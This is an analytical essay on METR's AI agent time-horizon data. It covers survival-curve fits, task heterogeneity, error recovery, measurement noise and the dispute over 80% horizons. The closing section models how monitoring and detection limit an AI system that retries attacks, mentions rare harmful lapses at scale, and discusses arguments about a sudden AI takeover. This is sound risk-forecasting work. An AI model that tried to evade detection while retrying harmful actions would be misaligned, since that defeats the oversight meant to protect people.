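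The Weibull and logistic curves were each the better fit for seven language models, and a statistical criterion applied to all the data slightly favoured the logistic. Hamilton warned that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for early models that fail almost immediately.

These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. He had therefore expected its shape parameter to be closer to the human one, but it was similar to that of other AI agents, which he suspected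 was due to noise.

Ord also pointed out that the choice of curve matters a lot at high success rates. The Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at about one twentieth of the logistic estimate, and the data cannot show which is right. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

METR's logistic curve also implies a falling hazard for nearly all the slopes reported earlier, so the result does not depend on choosing the Weibull curve. The logistic hazard is b(1 − S)/t, where b is the slope, and it falls steadily as tasks get longer whenever b is 1 or less.

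### How a mix of tasks produces a falling hazard

Hamilton interprets these curves to mean that an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail later, and that people show this pattern more strongly because they are better at correcting errors. Demographers explain such curves differently. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) showed in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that a group's hazard can fall even if each member's stays constant, because the members at highest risk drop out first.

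In Vaupel and Yashin's simplest example, 80% of a population has a constant hazard of 0.06 and the other 20% has a constant hazard of 0.01. The average hazard starts at 0.05. By time 50, three quarters of the survivors belong to the low-risk group and the average has fallen to 0.022. It keeps falling towards 0.01, although no individual's hazard changes. Vaupel and Yashin apply this to released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. This pattern could arise without any change in each person's risk if some have reformed and the rest soon return to prison.

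If each individual's hazard is constant, the average hazard among survivors falls at a rate equal to the variance of their hazards, so it stays flat only if they all have the same hazard. *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* derives this rule for infections. In Vaupel and Yashin's example, the initial variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0004, so the average hazard at first falls by 0.0004 per unit of time.

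Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task. The last column shows a single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon, about three hours.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 84% | 92% | 94% |
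| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 79% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 40% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

The average is worse than the constant-hazard prediction on short tasks and better on long ones, the pattern that led Ord to change his mind. The 80% horizon is about 40 minutes. A Weibull curve through the 80% and 50% horizons has a shape parameter of 0.75, in the middle of Hamilton's range for leading models.

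Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazards rise. If tasks differ only by a constant multiplier on their hazards, a fitted shape of 0.6 shows that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, but it could also be 1 or 2. In one of Zhao's simulations, the fitted shape was 0.53 even though the hazard was constant within each task.

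Ord had already noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that mixing tasks with different hazards would make the overall hazard appear to fall. He makes the same point in the main text about mixing people of different ability, so the human figure of 0.37 may partly reflect differences between METR's participants.

Tasks do differ in this way, as GPT-5's mix of constant successes and constant failures on tasks of similar length showed.

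Researchers can follow the same prisoners for a year, but METR's one-hour and ten-hour tasks are different tasks, and its fitted curve uses only whether each run succeeded in the end. A lower hazard at ten hours means that the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. It cannot show that an agent nine hours into a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

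### What two runs of one task reveal

Repeated runs can remove part of the ambiguity. If the hazard is constant within tasks, attempting a one-hour task twice exposes the agent to as much risk as attempting an equally difficult two-hour task once. If the mix of difficulties is also the same at both lengths, pass^2 on one-hour tasks should equal pass@1 on two-hour tasks. In the example above, both are 58%.

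Zhao generalises this to hazards that change. If κ_task is the Weibull shape within a task, then

pass^2 at length t = pass@1 at length 2^(1/κ_task) × t

The match for a one-hour task is shorter than two hours if the hazard rises (1.4 hours when κ_task is 2) and longer than two hours if it falls (3.2 hours when κ_task is 0.6).

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in the main analyses. Among models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the 95% interval indicated a rising hazard for all five in METR's older data and nine of ten in the newer data. But when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people, these counts fell to three of five and none of ten. Runs launched together may also share a temporary fault, which would make the hazard appear to rise when it does not. The evidence for a rise is therefore weak,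 but it still undermines the claim that METR's data show a fall.

The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. An analyst normally cannot test this from final outcomes, because one survival curve can fit any results in which success falls with task length, whatever happened early in the long tasks.

Zhao tested the assumption on an arithmetic task in which a program can check every step. Given a starting number and two lists, the model computes each new number by multiplying the last one by an entry from the first list and adding an entry from the second. Zhao gave 100 such chains to Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, in versions of 24 and 48 steps. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions, but the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and only 573 of 800 runs of the long one, a gap of 15.5 percentage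 points. With a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

The largest cause was the length of the lists in the prompt, although doubling them added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words) in the Qwen3-8B experiment. A longer task can therefore make a model less reliable on steps it handles well in a shorter one. In data on final outcomes, this effect looks like a hazard that rises as the model works, so it may also explain some of the apparent rise in METR's data. It is unknown whether METR's long tasks start with more demanding material than its short ones.

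### Recording when a run fails

A better record would give the step at which each run first went wrong. Runs that finish without an error are still useful, because they show that any failure would have come later. Statisticians call such runs censored, and standard methods handle them. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this approach on episodes of up to 20 steps, though it studies when an agent decides to stop, not when it makes an error. It estimates a separate hazard for each step and measures how that hazard varies with the model and the experimental conditions.

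Even with timing data, if an analyst pools runs from many tasks, the runs that last longest will come mostly from the easy ones. Repeating the same task removes that effect, because every run then faces the same difficulty. Runs may still differ, for instance if some start with a better plan, but the pattern would at least describe the agent's behavior on that task. Giving the same task in a short and a long version, as Zhao did, shows whether length itself changes the early steps.

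In Zhao's arithmetic chains, failures accumulated faster in the second half of long runs than in the first, at least for some chains. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting number, its error rate returned to the level of a short task, so the later steps were no harder in themselves.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows why it also helps to record the kind of failure. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, processed 400 records one at a time, and for each it had to add two numbers, update a counter and notice whether the record's code had appeared before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps across 20 runs, and errors in processing each record stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. But the hazard of misjudging whether a code was a repeat rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

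Even that rise does not show that the model became less reliable as the run went on. The later steps were harder, because codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late in the run, and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. A single success rate for the whole run would not have shown any of this, and Serval notes that a constant error rate and a rising one can produce similar survival curves.

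### Accuracy per step

When every step is easy and visible, the constant-hazard model becomes a statement about step accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that completes each step with probability p and cannot recover from an error. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n, so the number of steps it completes with probability s is

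n = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has a 50% chance of completing 693.

The same improvement can therefore look like either kind of gain. On a benchmark of single steps, the score rises by less than one point, which looks like a small gain in reliability. On tasks of 300 steps, success rises from 5% to 74%, so the ceiling appears to have risen. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress.

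"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested execution separately from planning by giving models a dictionary of words and numbers, then one word per turn. The models had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Most were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones weren't held back by knowledge or planning.

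Step accuracy also fell as runs went on, which contradicts the constant-hazard model. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed how many of a model's earlier answers were wrong in the record it saw, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the record was entirely correct, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the record was correct, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors.

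Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. It also let models do much more in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps.

Self-conditioning cannot explain an agent's first error, because until then its record contains no errors. If one error fails the task, as in the constant-hazard model, the effect does not change the success curve. It matters on tasks where errors can be repaired, because it makes further errors more likely while the agent can still recover.

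### Recovery from errors

Most real work allows some repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model with three rates: q for introducing an error, r for recovering from it and b for letting it become a failure. A fraction b/(b + r) of errors then ends in failure, so if errors are rare and their effects are settled quickly, the hazard is roughly

q × b/(b + r)

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and never recovers has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it has the same chance on a task of about 690 steps, just as it would if its step accuracy rose to 99.9%. Two agents with equal accuracy per step could therefore differ greatly in the length of task they can complete.

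Evidence from real agents suggests that they often recover poorly from mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs on coding, command-line and biology tasks. Many runs never recovered after the first mistake, and agents seldom noticed their errors, according to the summary in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The same paper reports that a coding agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

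That drop resembles self-conditioning, but the mix of tasks could also produce it. Failed edits are more common on hard tasks, where the next edit is also more likely to fail. A similar doubt applies to an apparent improvement in *When to Intervene?* (2026). Once agents had recovered from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of other types. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may just be easy to fix. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect because they chose the errors themselves, though the task was artificial.

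The remedy may also differ between artificial and real tasks. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns, which hid many of its old mistakes. This works when the model needs only the latest total. But an agent that has damaged a file or booked the wrong flight has left an error outside its own record. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tests errors in the record separately from errors in the world. As its title indicates, deleting a mistake from the record makes matters worse if its consequences remain.

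## What the present data can and cannot distinguish

Few evaluators record the step at which each run fails. Most of what outsiders know about the success curves of leading systems comes from METR's table of passes and failures on 228 tasks, so analysts have to infer from it how much reliability and the ceiling have each risen. Several weaknesses in the data can make one kind of gain look like the other. METR studied most of them on Claude Opus 4.6, because in early 2026 that model was closest to the limits of the task suite.

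### How one end of the curve moves the other

Occasional failures on short tasks flatten METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6, which lengthens its 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon. METR found no other system whose 50% horizon depended substantially on such failures. Weaker systems fail many long tasks, and those failures constrain the curve at long task lengths. Few tasks were hard enough to constrain the curve for Opus 4.6 in this way, so its failures on short tasks had more influence on the slope. The distortion is therefore largest at the newest point on the chart, where readers look for a change in the trend.

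The slips that matter are probably on tasks that take several minutes rather than several seconds, because leaving out the suite's 66 very short software tasks changes METR's horizons by less than 10%.

Conversely, METR warns that better results on tasks a system completes about 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon. The table shows an invented case with the same number of tasks at each of five lengths. The new system matches the old one on the three shortest lengths and beats it on the two longest. The last two columns come from fitting METR's formula to each row.

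| System | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 4.3 h | 17 h | Fitted 50% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95% | 85% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 64 min | 19 min |
| New | 95% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 103 min | 17 min |

The new system is no worse than the old one at any task, but its 80% horizon is shorter. Its 50% horizon is 60% longer, although it still completes exactly half of the 64-minute tasks. Reliability has not changed, but someone who compared only the two horizons would conclude that it had fallen and that the ceiling had risen.

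A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* defended the logistic curve by arguing that success falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero over some range of task lengths, and that any sensible method will put the 50% horizon near the middle of that range. This is a fair defence of the 50% horizon as a rough summary, but it doesn't help distinguish reliability gains from ceiling gains. That distinction depends on how wide the range is and what happens at its two ends.

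METR's suggested remedy is a flexible curve that must fall as tasks get longer but can otherwise take any shape. It had not adopted one partly because it wanted a method that was easy to understand, and because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought. When METR later tried a range of reasonable curves on Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. One flexible method, which estimates each part of the curve from the half of the tasks closest to it in length, predicted unseen results about as well as the usual formula. However, flexible curves can't make up for tasks that the suite lacks.

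### Errors in task length

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. METR measured the error in human times by comparing different people's times on the same task, and the error in estimates by comparing them with times that people later recorded. About 80% of times from single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4.

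These errors push the two horizons in opposite directions. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too high, so a success on a "20-hour" task may really be a success on a 10-hour one. This lengthens the 50% horizons of systems whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the suite. Some tasks recorded at 15 minutes actually take an hour, and failures on them make a system look unreliable on short tasks, which shortens 80% horizons for systems of every strength. A strong system therefore appears to have a higher ceiling and lower reliability than it does.

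METR corrects for these errors by adding artificial noise to the data and extrapolating back to zero noise. The next table shows how this correction changes Opus 4.6's horizons under four different curves. Except in the top row, the uncorrected figures are approximate because they are calculated from METR's corrected ones.

| Curve | Uncorrected 50% and 80% horizons | Ratio | Corrected 50% and 80% horizons | Ratio |
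|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 11 h 59 min, 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 7 h 38 min, 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Same, with an upper limit of 99.5% | 11 h 10 min, 1 h 17 min | 8.8 | 7 h 4 min, 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min, 1 h 8 min | 9.9 | 6 h 49 min, 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min, 1 h 35 min | 5.2 | 7 h 51 min, 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |

Before the correction, the ratio of the two horizons depends heavily on the choice of curve. After it, the ratio is between 5 and 6 for all four curves. On private tasks alone, the corrected horizons are shorter, but with separate slopes the ratio is again about 5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Opus 4.6, had an uncorrected ratio of 6, which would drop to 5 if its 80% horizon rose by the 20% that METR suggests as a rough correction. Most of the apparent increase in the ratio between the two systems therefore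 disappears.

The correction is fragile, though. When METR doubled the noise in the data, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled, so extending the trend to zero noise gives a plausible estimate rather than a measurement. In a cruder check that avoids extrapolation, METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as if it took exactly 8, and recent 50% horizons fell by only 10% to 15%. Some stayed above 8 hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks cannot account for them.

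Not every error in human times confuses the two kinds of gain. If all the times are twice too long, every horizon halves, but the slopes, the ratios between horizons and the doubling time stay the same. METR thinks its times probably are too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. A similar argument covers errors that grow steadily with task length. Suppose the true length t′ is related to the recorded length t by

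ln t′ = γ ln t + c

for some constants γ and c. Rewriting METR's formula in terms of t′ divides every system's slope by γ and multiplies the growth of every log horizon by γ. The doubling time changes, but a system whose slope was 20% steeper than another's is still 20% steeper. So random errors, and errors concentrated at particular lengths, are the ones that can make a system look more or less reliable than others with the same 50% horizon.

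This helps to explain why, in ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, errors in human times could more than double or halve the horizons but hardly moved the doubling time. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. METR's stronger contractors may also have taken on the harder tasks, though this has not been tested. The resulting error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time, but if it grew steadily it would not create a false trend in the slopes.

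### Beyond the longest tasks

The longest tasks in METR's suite in early 2026 took 30 hours. At that length, METR's separate fit for Opus 4.6 still predicts 37% success and the shared-slope fit predicts 25%, so the ceiling lay outside the data on either curve. METR could observe that Opus 4.6 succeeded more often than earlier systems on the longest tasks available, but it had no data on how the curve continued beyond them.

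Telling 37% from 25% would take about 120 independent tasks of that length, given the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR had about 230 tasks of all lengths. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, recalled that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks.

Even the 50% point was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. When METR tried to correct the flexible curve for noise, some of the refitted curves for Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%, so they had no 50% horizon. The logistic formula always produces a 50% horizon because it continues downwards at the same slope whether or not there are tasks to check it against.

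### The dispute over 80% horizons

The same reanalysis, by Jonas Moss, gives each task its own difficulty, so an "80% horizon" can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

The 80% horizon for a random task can be much shorter than the typical 80% horizon, which is for tasks of average difficulty. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1.5 on tasks of average difficulty has a typical 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If half the tasks of every length are as hard as average tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks a quarter as long, the 50% horizon for a random task is still an hour, but the 80% horizon is only 11 minutes.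 If the factor is ten instead of four, the 80% horizon drops below 5 minutes. The hard tasks lower the average success rate much more than the easy ones raise it, because success on easy tasks is already close to 100%.

Moss found a roughly tenfold gap in METR's data between the time horizon for a typical task and the horizon for a random one. Moss argued that METR had reported something like the typical-task horizon and so overstated what systems could do at 80% success. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, compared with the 42 minutes METR had reported.

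People at METR replied that their method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length already make the curve flatter. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR measured the typical horizon, but doubted that its figure was truly marginal, since METR never explicitly averages over tasks of different difficulty.

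METR's argument is stronger on this point. In the example with a factor of four, the two horizons for random tasks are 60 minutes and 11 minutes. These correspond to a slope of 0.8 in METR's formula, close to what METR usually finds, although the slope for tasks of equal difficulty is 1.5. But if METR's reply is right, METR and Moss were estimating roughly the same quantity, and the reply doesn't explain why METR got 42 minutes and Moss got 5 minutes.

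The METR statistician whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's also used the marginal definition. His 50% horizons were often longer too, so part of the difference has nothing to do with how tasks vary. The rest may come from experts' estimates of task length. He suspected that errors in these estimates appear in Moss's model as real differences in difficulty, so he estimated the variation separately for tasks with measured times and used only those to calculate horizons. The estimates are poor enough for this to matter. He had heard that only about 60% were within a factor of 3 of the measured time on tasks where METR had both.

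Moss agreed that this could explain the shorter horizons, and said that estimates at 80% success depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. That seems right, because three careful analyses of much the same data differ by more than a factor of ten. The dispute is mostly about how reliable systems are at a given moment. Moss's typical and marginal horizons differ by a roughly constant factor, so the choice between them has much less effect on how fast reliability appears to be rising.

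Scoring the horizons on unseen tasks would settle the matter better than arguing about definitions. At the 80% level, Nguyen and Fithian's score gives a penalty of 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer task. If the true success rate on a task is 90%, the average penalty is 0.08 when the task falls below the horizon and 0.18 when it falls above, so a horizon that is too short scores worse. The two average penalties are equal when the true rate is exactly 80%, and a horizon that is too long also scores worse. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models score better than METR's shared-slope curve, and one of them averages over tasks of different difficulty, as Moss does. The same score could test whether 5 minutes was too low an estimate for Opus 4.5.

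### Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI, which makes horizons in that range difficult to interpret. If these tasks were all exactly equally hard, raising a system's success rate on them from 79% to 81% would move its 80% horizon from under 2 minutes to over 30 minutes. Most users would not notice the change, but it would look like a fifteenfold improvement.

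The real relation is not quite flat, but the effect is large. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ substantially from METR's for six systems with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. At any task length, the success rates of a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differ much less than those of other pairs with a fourfold gap in horizon. For the strongest systems, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve.

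Despite that agreement, comparisons between 50% and 80% horizons can still mislead. During 2025 the leading systems' 50% horizons were already an hour or more, but their 80% horizons were still passing through this range, from 10 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 24 for o3 and 32 for GPT-5. A small general improvement should therefore have moved the 80% horizon much further than the 50% horizon. METR's published figures do not show such a jump, but the formula behind them assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of time, which would smooth the jump out. The similar growth of the two horizons is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that reliability and the ceiling rise together.

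### Wrong answer keys

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as a failure. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguities. Leading models still failed some of the simple questions that remained, such as primary-school maths problems, so faulty answer keys had not caused all the earlier failures.

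Errors in a benchmark's answer key hide reliability gains more than ceiling gains. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that an old model gets 98% of the other questions right while a new one gets 99.5%. The true failure rate has fallen by three quarters, from 2% to 0.5%. But if both models are marked wrong on every question with a faulty answer, they score 96.0% and 97.5%, and the failure rate appears to fall only from 4.0% to 2.5%. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the faulty questions make up a growing share of the failures. On a hard benchmark where scores rise from 10% to 30%, the same errors would hardly matter.

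Repeated runs reveal some of these faults but not all. A model that knows the right answer will fail a wrongly marked question on every run, just as it would if it lacked the ability. An ambiguous question can look like unreliability, because the model may give different defensible answers on different runs when the key accepts only one. Someone has to read the questions to tell these cases apart from real mistakes. Questions that strong models fail on every run and weaker models get right are a good place to start, since they are unlikely to be too hard.

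Faulty tasks in METR's suite do the most harm when they are short. If one of the 66 very short tasks were broken, a perfect system would fail 1.5% of them, three times the 0.5% failure rate METR assumed when it tried an upper limit on the success curve. The broken task would also make the fitted curve shallower.

### How many tasks rare failures need

A system that completes n tasks without a failure may still have a considerable failure rate f. The reasoning used earlier for unbroken runs of failures also applies to unbroken successes, and gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

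f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It takes 300 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Eight runs on each of 38 tasks make 304 runs, which would bound the failure rate near 1% if they were independent. The bound is looser if results on the same task tend to repeat. With an intraclass correlation of 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems, each set of eight runs is worth about 1.3 independent runs. The 304 runs are then worth about 49, and the bound rises to about 6%. An evaluator who wants to know how often a system fails easy work therefore needs many different easy tasks.

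Showing that one system is more reliable than another takes even more tasks. The table gives the approximate number of tasks each system would have to attempt for an 80% chance of detecting a halved failure rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Tasks per system |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

Giving both systems the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out. The first row also applies to the ceiling, since a rise in success from 10% to 20% on very hard tasks is just as difficult to detect as a fall in failures from 20% to 10% on easy ones. METR's 228 tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours, so only a fraction of them are at the easy or hard end for any one system. That is enough to follow a trend across dozens of systems in which the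 50% horizon has grown more than a hundredfold, but not to tell whether a particular new model has halved its failure rate on short tasks.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added new tasks to address the shortage of long ones. METR had regarded measurements above 16 hours on the previous suite as unreliable, so the new tasks extend the range over which it can observe success and failure. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

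Even an accurate 50% horizon does not determine how a system performs on much shorter or much longer tasks. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 24 hours. If its slope is 0.84, the value fitted to METR's older data when all systems share one slope, its 80% horizon is about 4.6 hours and its 10% horizon is about 330 hours. If its slope is 0.6, like that of Opus 4.6 when fitted separately, its 80% horizon is about 2.4 hours and its 10% horizon is over 900 hours. A user would find these two systems quite different, and neither slope necessarily holds on the new tasks.

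Longer tasks also bring back the problem of measuring difficulty. Newsroom America says the added tasks are "estimated" to take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR earlier found larger errors in estimates than in timed attempts, so relying on estimates could flatten the curve at the long end, even as the new tasks reduce the need to extrapolate. Nguyen and Fithian, writing about the older suite, warned that difficulty might also stop rising evenly with human time beyond 30 hours. There could be another nearly flat stretch or an unusually steep one, and an analyst who assumes a straight line would miss it. If so, going from 15 to 30 hours would be a different-sized improvement than going from 30 to 60.

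The update also covers work that requires judgement, including one task in which models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This shortfall could come from small errors on most arguments or complete misjudgement of a few, and an average score does not show which. Scoring each argument repeatedly would at least show which errors persist.

The models designed no useful AI evaluations, but how strongly this indicates a limit on what they can do depends on the number of designs. If there were 20, a model that produces a useful design 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing no useful ones. If the ceiling includes any task a model completes at least 10% of the time, this task would already be within that model's ceiling.

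## What the distinction changes in forecasts of dangerous capabilities

A model that produces a useful design 14% of the time is too unreliable for most routine work, but it may be good enough for someone who can request 60 designs and test each one. Similarly, some harmful uses become possible once a system succeeds occasionally, while others require it to succeed nearly every time. How reliable the system must be depends mostly on the consequences of a failed attempt.

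### What a failed attempt costs

If attempts are cheap and success is easy to check, a low success rate is enough. A system with a 5% chance per try has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent tries. Searching software for security flaws is one such task, because a program can often test whether a suspected flaw is real. The forecaster then needs to know when the success rate on the hard task will rise from practically zero to a few percent, which is a question about the ceiling. For attempts this cheap, even the 10% point is too strict a measure, and the 1% point would be better. Later gains in reliability mainly save money by reducing the average number of tries per success, from 20 at a 5% success rate to two at 50%.

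If the failures are persistent, extra tries are useless to someone who needs one particular target, but someone who would accept any target can try 60 different ones and still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

If a long chain of steps has to run without help, reliability matters most. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step chain 36% of the time. The completion rate rises to 67% at 98% reliability per step, and to 98% at 99.9% reliability per step.

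Many harmful plans fall somewhere in between, because a failed attempt may alert somebody. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failure leads to detection, which ends the campaign, with probability d. The chance of succeeding before detection is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose a system retries an attack until it succeeds or defenders notice a failure. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the system eventually succeeds 84% of the time when defenders notice one failure in 100, 34% when they notice one in ten, and 10% when they notice half. If each attempt has a 50% chance, it succeeds 67% of the time even when defenders notice half of the failures. Good monitoring therefore removes much of the advantage of retrying, so a system must be much more reliable to be dangerous.

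A fourth kind of risk comes from the AI system's own lapses. If a company runs a model billions of times, a harmful action that almost never happens in a single run can become likely to happen at least once.

| How the harm comes about | What matters most | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One success among many cheap, checkable tries | Ceiling | pass@k on hard tasks |
| A long chain of steps without help | Reliability | Success on whole chains, accuracy per step |
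| Success before anyone notices | Success rate and monitoring together | Success and detection per attempt |
| A rare lapse in a widely used system | The most error-prone situations | How lapse rates vary between requests |

### Whether occasional success is enough

Some people expect occasional success to be transformative on hard enough tasks. A proof of a famous conjecture is worth the same whether it took one attempt or ten thousand. How impressive a system looks also depends on whether we count occasional successes or only reliable ones. Cotra reports that METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably.

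The opposing view is that unreliability holds back real use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton reliability study, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly through work where mistakes are costly. One example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. After METR's November update, Kapoor said it was no surprise that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

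*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) argues that the gap between what AI agents can do and what they can do reliably protects people, for now, against a sudden AI takeover. Skorburg expects the gap to close as people rebuild their work around AI, and worries more about that gradual change than about a sudden takeover. Unlike the developers of today's agents, Waymo made its driverless taxis reliable within a small, sunny part of suburban Phoenix before extending them to harder conditions. By June 2026, they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver.

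Much of this disagreement is about different risks. A hospital avoids an unreliable tool because it has to deal with the consequences of the tool's mistakes. Someone searching for a security flaw can simply discard failed attempts, so the argument from slow adoption gives much less reassurance about that kind of misuse. The argument is more convincing for plans that would require an AI system to act for weeks without being caught. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* similarly argues that users need a higher success rate when results are hard to verify or failures have serious consequences. Software engineering results are relatively easy to verify, and careful backups can make many failures reversible.

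The main question is whether long projects can be divided into short pieces that someone can check. If a checker catches every error in the 20-step chain with a 95% success rate per step, and the system gets one retry per step, its chance of finishing rises from 36% to 95%. If the checker catches only half the errors, the chance is 59%. Cotra thinks many projects lasting months are bundles of shorter tasks, so agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. But she doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

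Some evidence suggests that AI can have large effects before it can reliably do long tasks. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written early in 2026, guessed that AI companies would need models with horizons of about six months to double the speed of their internal research. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was already progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Public models at the time had 50% horizons of about a day. Evidently, an agent can speed up research substantially without being able to finish six-month projects, if researchers can check and correct its work.

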